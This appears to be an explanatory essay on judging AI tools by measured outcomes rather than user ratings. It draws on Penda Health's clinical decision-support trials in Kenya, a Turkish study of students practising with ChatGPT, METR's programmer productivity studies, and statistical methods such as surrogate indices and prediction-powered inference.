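Asking a chatbot about the same quarrel from each person's side can expose unfair advice, but it doesn't show how either person fared afterwards. Finding that out requires an outcome measure, a direct observation of what happened to the person affected. Researchers have collected both outcomes and user opinions for a few AI tools.

### Clinicians and patients in Nairobi

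Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick, a yellow warning or a red alert, and the clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing. The clinician rates the tool, but its advice affects the patient, who never sees it.

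Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. She credits AI Consult: "That's something I would have missed on any other day." The specialist's diagnosis makes this better evidence than a thumbs-up, but one case can't show how often the tool helps.

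In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared the two groups over almost 40,000 visits. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, and OpenAI paid for the study.

All 36 clinicians who answered a survey about the tool said it improved the care they gave, and three-quarters called the improvement substantial. Clinicians rated about one in eight of its messages, and 94.5% of those ratings were thumbs-up.

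A panel of 108 physicians judged the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. After a month of getting used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The reported figures imply that treatment errors still occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it.

It is less clear that patients did better. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients gave an answer. The physicians had also judged written notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping.

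A second trial followed patients more closely. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days and lost track of fewer than 1%. Kenyan family physicians then decided which of the reported problems counted as treatment failures, such as returning with unresolved symptoms or needing emergency care.

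Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably changed because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the group without it.

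The notes improved again, with 71% higher odds of an appropriate treatment plan. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups. The clinicians in the first study therefore seem to have been right that the tool improved their work, but their approval did not show whether more patients recovered.

The trial doesn't rule out a benefit to patients. Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, and the result is consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A heart defect like the one Njeri found might also take longer than 14 days to cause visible trouble. And clinicians often didn't follow good advice. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only about 20%.

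### Students who practised with ChatGPT

A student who rates an AI tutor is also the person it is meant to help, but she can still misjudge what she has learned. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different help with mathematics practice. Some classes used GPT Base, which resembled ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which was designed to give hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton, *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*). The rest had only their notes and textbook.

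Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students who practiced without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice, and its safeguards prevented most of the drop in exam scores. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used GPT Base as a crutch.

According to The Hechinger Report, the students did not think that ChatGPT had made them learn less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better. This mistake is easy to make because a student who finishes a page of problems with help sees the correct answers but, like the job trainees, can't see how she would have done without that help.

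The exam was also taken straight after practice. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes it as the second phase of each study session, so the scores may not reflect what students remembered a year later.

Students' opinions can also be right. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports an experiment with fewer than 200 undergraduates, who learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor as in their usual class and viewed it favourably. A developer who had only those opinions could not have distinguished this tutor from GPT Base.

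When teachers use AI, the people rating it are not the pupils it is meant to benefit. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft study described by FutureEd and not yet peer-reviewed, followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in Turkey. Alp Sungu, who worked on both Turkish studies, suspects that teachers let AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input, and that the results are not good enough. A teacher might still rate the tool highly because it saved an evening's work.

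### Programmers who felt faster

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a similar gap among experienced programmers in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 programmers to list tasks from their own software projects, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%. Across the 246 tasks, the programmers actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

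The programmers reported their own times, so the study compared two kinds of self-report. An honest programmer needs only a clock to record how long a task took, but estimating how much time AI saved also requires guessing how long the task would have taken without it.

These results are now out of date because the tools have changed a great deal. METR (2026) repeated the experiment, starting in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten programmers who had taken part before, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the newcomers, tasks took 4% less time (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

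METR considers even these figures a poor guide and thinks the true saving is probably larger. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, so the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were the most likely to be missing. Users who like a tool enough may not agree to the comparison that would show whether it helps them.

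### Ways to measure benefit

A randomised comparison shows what would have happened without the tool, but researchers have to decide what to randomise. METR randomised tasks, and Penda randomised clinicians. If each clinician had used AI Consult for half her patients, she could have applied what she learned to the other half. Korom and colleagues found signs of such learning. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. It stayed between 45% and 50% among the other clinicians, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show.

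The UK Government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* (2024) also covers quasi-experimental and theory-based methods for cases where evaluators cannot assign a tool at random. A quasi-experiment might compare clinics that received the tool early with similar clinics that received it later. A theory-based evaluation examines each step by which the tool is supposed to help.

Following up a small random sample thoroughly is usually better than sending everyone a survey that most people ignore. Suppose an organisation picks 500 people at random, 200 reply, and 116 of those have benefited. That is 58% of the replies, but the share among all 500 could be anywhere from 23% to 83%, depending on how many of the 300 who didn't reply also benefited. Agweyu and colleagues avoided this problem by phoning people every day until they answered.

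Some outcomes need an expert's judgement, and the expert should not know who had the tool. The check should also differ from whatever the tool rewards. Korom and colleagues had both physicians and GPT-4.1 grade the notes. The physicians' grades showed 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, while GPT-4.1's showed 21.5% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as a possible reason for the gap, since AI Consult also uses a language model to judge the notes. But the AI graders agreed with physicians more often than physicians agreed with one another, so AI grading could extend the physicians' check to far more visits if physicians keep grading a sample.

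When an outcome takes years to appear, researchers can use short-term measures that have predicted it in the past. The economist Susan Athey and her co-authors combine several such measures into a surrogate index. Researchers first use older data, where both early and late results are known, to fit a formula that predicts the late result from the early ones. They then run a new experiment, apply the formula to the early results of the treatment and control groups, and compare the predictions.

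Suppose older data show that each extra month of work in the first year after a training course goes with $400 more in annual pay ten years later. If a new course adds two months of work in the first year, the index predicts an $800 gain in annual pay. This prediction assumes that the course affects later pay only through the early measures and that the relationship in the older data still holds. A course that hurried people into jobs without prospects would violate the first assumption, and the prediction would be too high.

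In the Turkish experiment, practice scores failed badly as a surrogate for exam scores. Among students who practise alone, those with higher practice scores presumably do better on the exam. A formula fitted to data from such students would have predicted that GPT Base would raise exam scores, because it raised practice scores by 48%. Adding another early measure, such as how often a student simply asked for the answer, might have corrected the prediction.

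### Combining many ratings with a few outcomes

Ratings are plentiful and outcomes are scarce, but an organisation can use both. Suppose a chatbot advises 100,000 parents on helping a child who has fallen behind in reading. A model uses the parents' ratings to predict which children improved, and it predicts that 80% did. The organisation then picks 500 of the children at random and tests their reading:

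| | Improved | Did not improve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings predicted improvement | 275 | 130 | 405 |
| Ratings predicted no improvement | 15 | 80 | 95 |
| Total | 290 | 210 | 500 |

The ratings predicted that 81% of these 500 children would improve, but only 58% did. They were too optimistic by 23 percentage points, so the organisation subtracts 23 from the overall prediction:

80 − (81 − 58) = 57%

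Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It works even if the ratings are badly biased, as long as the 500 children are a random sample and the reading test is sound.

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the small sample. Each prediction is either correct, one too high or one too low, and the variance of these errors is about 0.237. The margin of error is therefore 1.96 × √(0.237/500), or about 4 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 61%. The 500 reading tests alone would have given 58%, with an interval from 54% to 62%, so the 100,000 ratings add almost no precision in this example.

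If the ratings had wrongly predicted improvement for only 8% of the children and missed it in 2%, the margin would have narrowed to about 2.7 points. Without the ratings, the organisation would have needed to test about 1,260 children for the same precision.

The correction applies only to the chatbot that produced those ratings. Suppose the organisation trains it further on parents' approval, and the ratings now predict that 88% of children improve. Subtracting the old 23 points gives 65%, an apparent gain of 8 points. But if a new random sample shows that only 45% improved, the chatbot has become worse and the ratings more misleading. The organisation has to test a new sample after each round of training and when different kinds of parents start using the chatbot.

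Even a correct 57% includes children who would have improved without the advice.

### Testing in stages

Few organisations can afford a trial of every new version. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* recommends that funders match the evaluation to a product's stage and not request impact evaluations too early. The Agency Fund, which funds social programmes, developed the framework. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, then brought together 30 experts to agree on standard practices. The resulting playbook came out in April 2026.

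The framework has four levels, and the evidence from Penda fits them well:

| Level | Question | Evidence from Penda |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI respond as it should? | An audit of 100 cases with an earlier version found no unsafe advice |
| Product | Do people use it, and does it engage them? | Clinicians used the earlier version in about 60% of visits; 94.5% of ratings of the next version were thumbs-up |
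| User | Does it change what users think, feel and do? | Physicians found fewer errors in the notes |
| Impact | Does it improve people's lives? | Treatment failures did not detectably fall |

Ratings belong mostly to the second level. A product that fails at that level is unlikely to help anyone, so it makes sense to check ratings before paying for a trial. If Penda had run its trial on the earlier version, it would have tested a tool that clinicians didn't use in about 40% of visits. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* argues for adding process evaluations, which look at how a tool works in practice. Penda's staff did something similar when they watched clinicians at work and found that the alerts arrived too slowly.

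The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* frames the third level of evaluation around "users' thoughts, feelings, and actions", so an organisation that stops there has studied only its users. Patients enter the evaluation only at the fourth level. The partner a user has quarrelled with would also enter there, if the evaluators counted her among the people whose lives should improve.

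### Cost, delay and consent

Measuring outcomes is expensive. METR's first study needed about 490 hours of programmers' time, or roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour, for only 16 people. Measuring rare outcomes costs even more. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

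A tool may have changed by the time its outcomes are known. Agweyu and colleagues finished enrolling patients in July 2025 and published in 2026, when newer models had long been available. They describe their result as a benchmark for its time and not a fixed estimate of what AI can do. Surrogates are attractive mainly because a developer who updates a model every few weeks can't wait a year for each result.

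It can also be hard to attribute an outcome to the tool. A patient's recovery depends on her illness, whether she takes the medicine and what she can afford, as well as on the clinician. Randomisation balances these influences across large groups, but they still make a small effect hard to detect. Clinicians who use the tool may also pass on what they learn to colleagues in the same building who don't. One clinician told Korom and colleagues that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

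Some measures that look like outcomes partly reflect patients' opinions. In the first Penda study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. A clinic that took not seeking care elsewhere as a sign of recovery would have rewarded inappropriate prescriptions. Korom and colleagues found this difference only when they looked back through the data, but it fits the evidence that some patients are more satisfied when they leave with a prescription.

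People who never used the system may not have agreed to be studied. The first Penda study relied on a general consent form that covered research and follow-up calls, and it excluded the 22% of eligible visits without that consent. An ethics committee decided this was enough because the study used routine data without names and did not change patients' care. Clinicians gave specific written consent to a survey about the tool. In the later trial, research assistants asked each patient for written consent and told them that clinicians would use an AI tool. About 3% of eligible patients declined.

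A clinic can ask a patient how she is doing because she is there in person. To ask a user's partner the same question, an AI company would first have to get her name from the user, then tell her that he had discussed her with a chatbot. If the user had asked how to leave a violent partner, contacting that partner could put the user in danger. A safer study would recruit couples in advance, with both people's consent, and randomly assign them to different versions of the chatbot. But couples who agree to this probably get on better than those whose quarrels do the most harm.

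### Gaming an outcome

People can game outcome measures as well as ratings. In Atlanta, Georgia, state investigators reported in 2011 that teachers and principals at dozens of schools had cheated on the 2009 state tests, in many cases by correcting pupils' answers. The investigators blamed pressure to meet test-score targets. A test score is normally much better evidence of learning than a parent's opinion, but not when staff have changed the answers.

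Nobody has documented such cheating at Penda, though staff could have gamed one of its measures. Managers tracked how often a visit ended with an unresolved red alert, and showed each clinician how she ranked against her colleagues. The rate fell from 35–40% to about 20%. A clinician could have lowered her rate by treating patients better or by typing whatever turned the alert green. The physicians' separate judgements suggest that much of the improvement was real, though the physicians also read only the notes.

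An organisation can make gaming harder by having someone other than the staff or the developer record the outcome, and by repeating a random share of the measurements, as the engineers did in Gujarat. It can also keep one measure out of both training and bonuses. If the rewarded measure rises and the unrewarded one does not, the organisation should find out why.

### When a rating is good enough

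A rating is often enough when it concerns the rater's own experience. Penda's clinicians could say whether alerts came too late or asked for tests their clinic didn't offer, and Penda didn't need a trial to fix either problem. In the first two weeks, about 13% of their ratings were thumbs-down. Later, after Penda had revised the tool's instructions, the weekly share was between 4% and 7%. This is decent evidence that clinicians found the alerts less annoying, though it may not show whether patients benefited.

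Ratings are also useful where no better evidence is practical. METR (2026), which introduces a later survey on AI use, calls surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence because they are cheap and can address questions that are hard to study otherwise. It adds that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. A programmer can probably report which tasks she now gives to AI more reliably than she can estimate how many hours this saves her.

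When the rater is not the person affected, it matters how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the organisation could reverse it. A clinic that uses clinicians' ratings to choose between two layouts for an alert can switch back the following week. If the clinic uses those ratings to decide which advice a tool should give, patients may be worse off for months before anyone notices, so the clinic should first follow up a random sample of patients.
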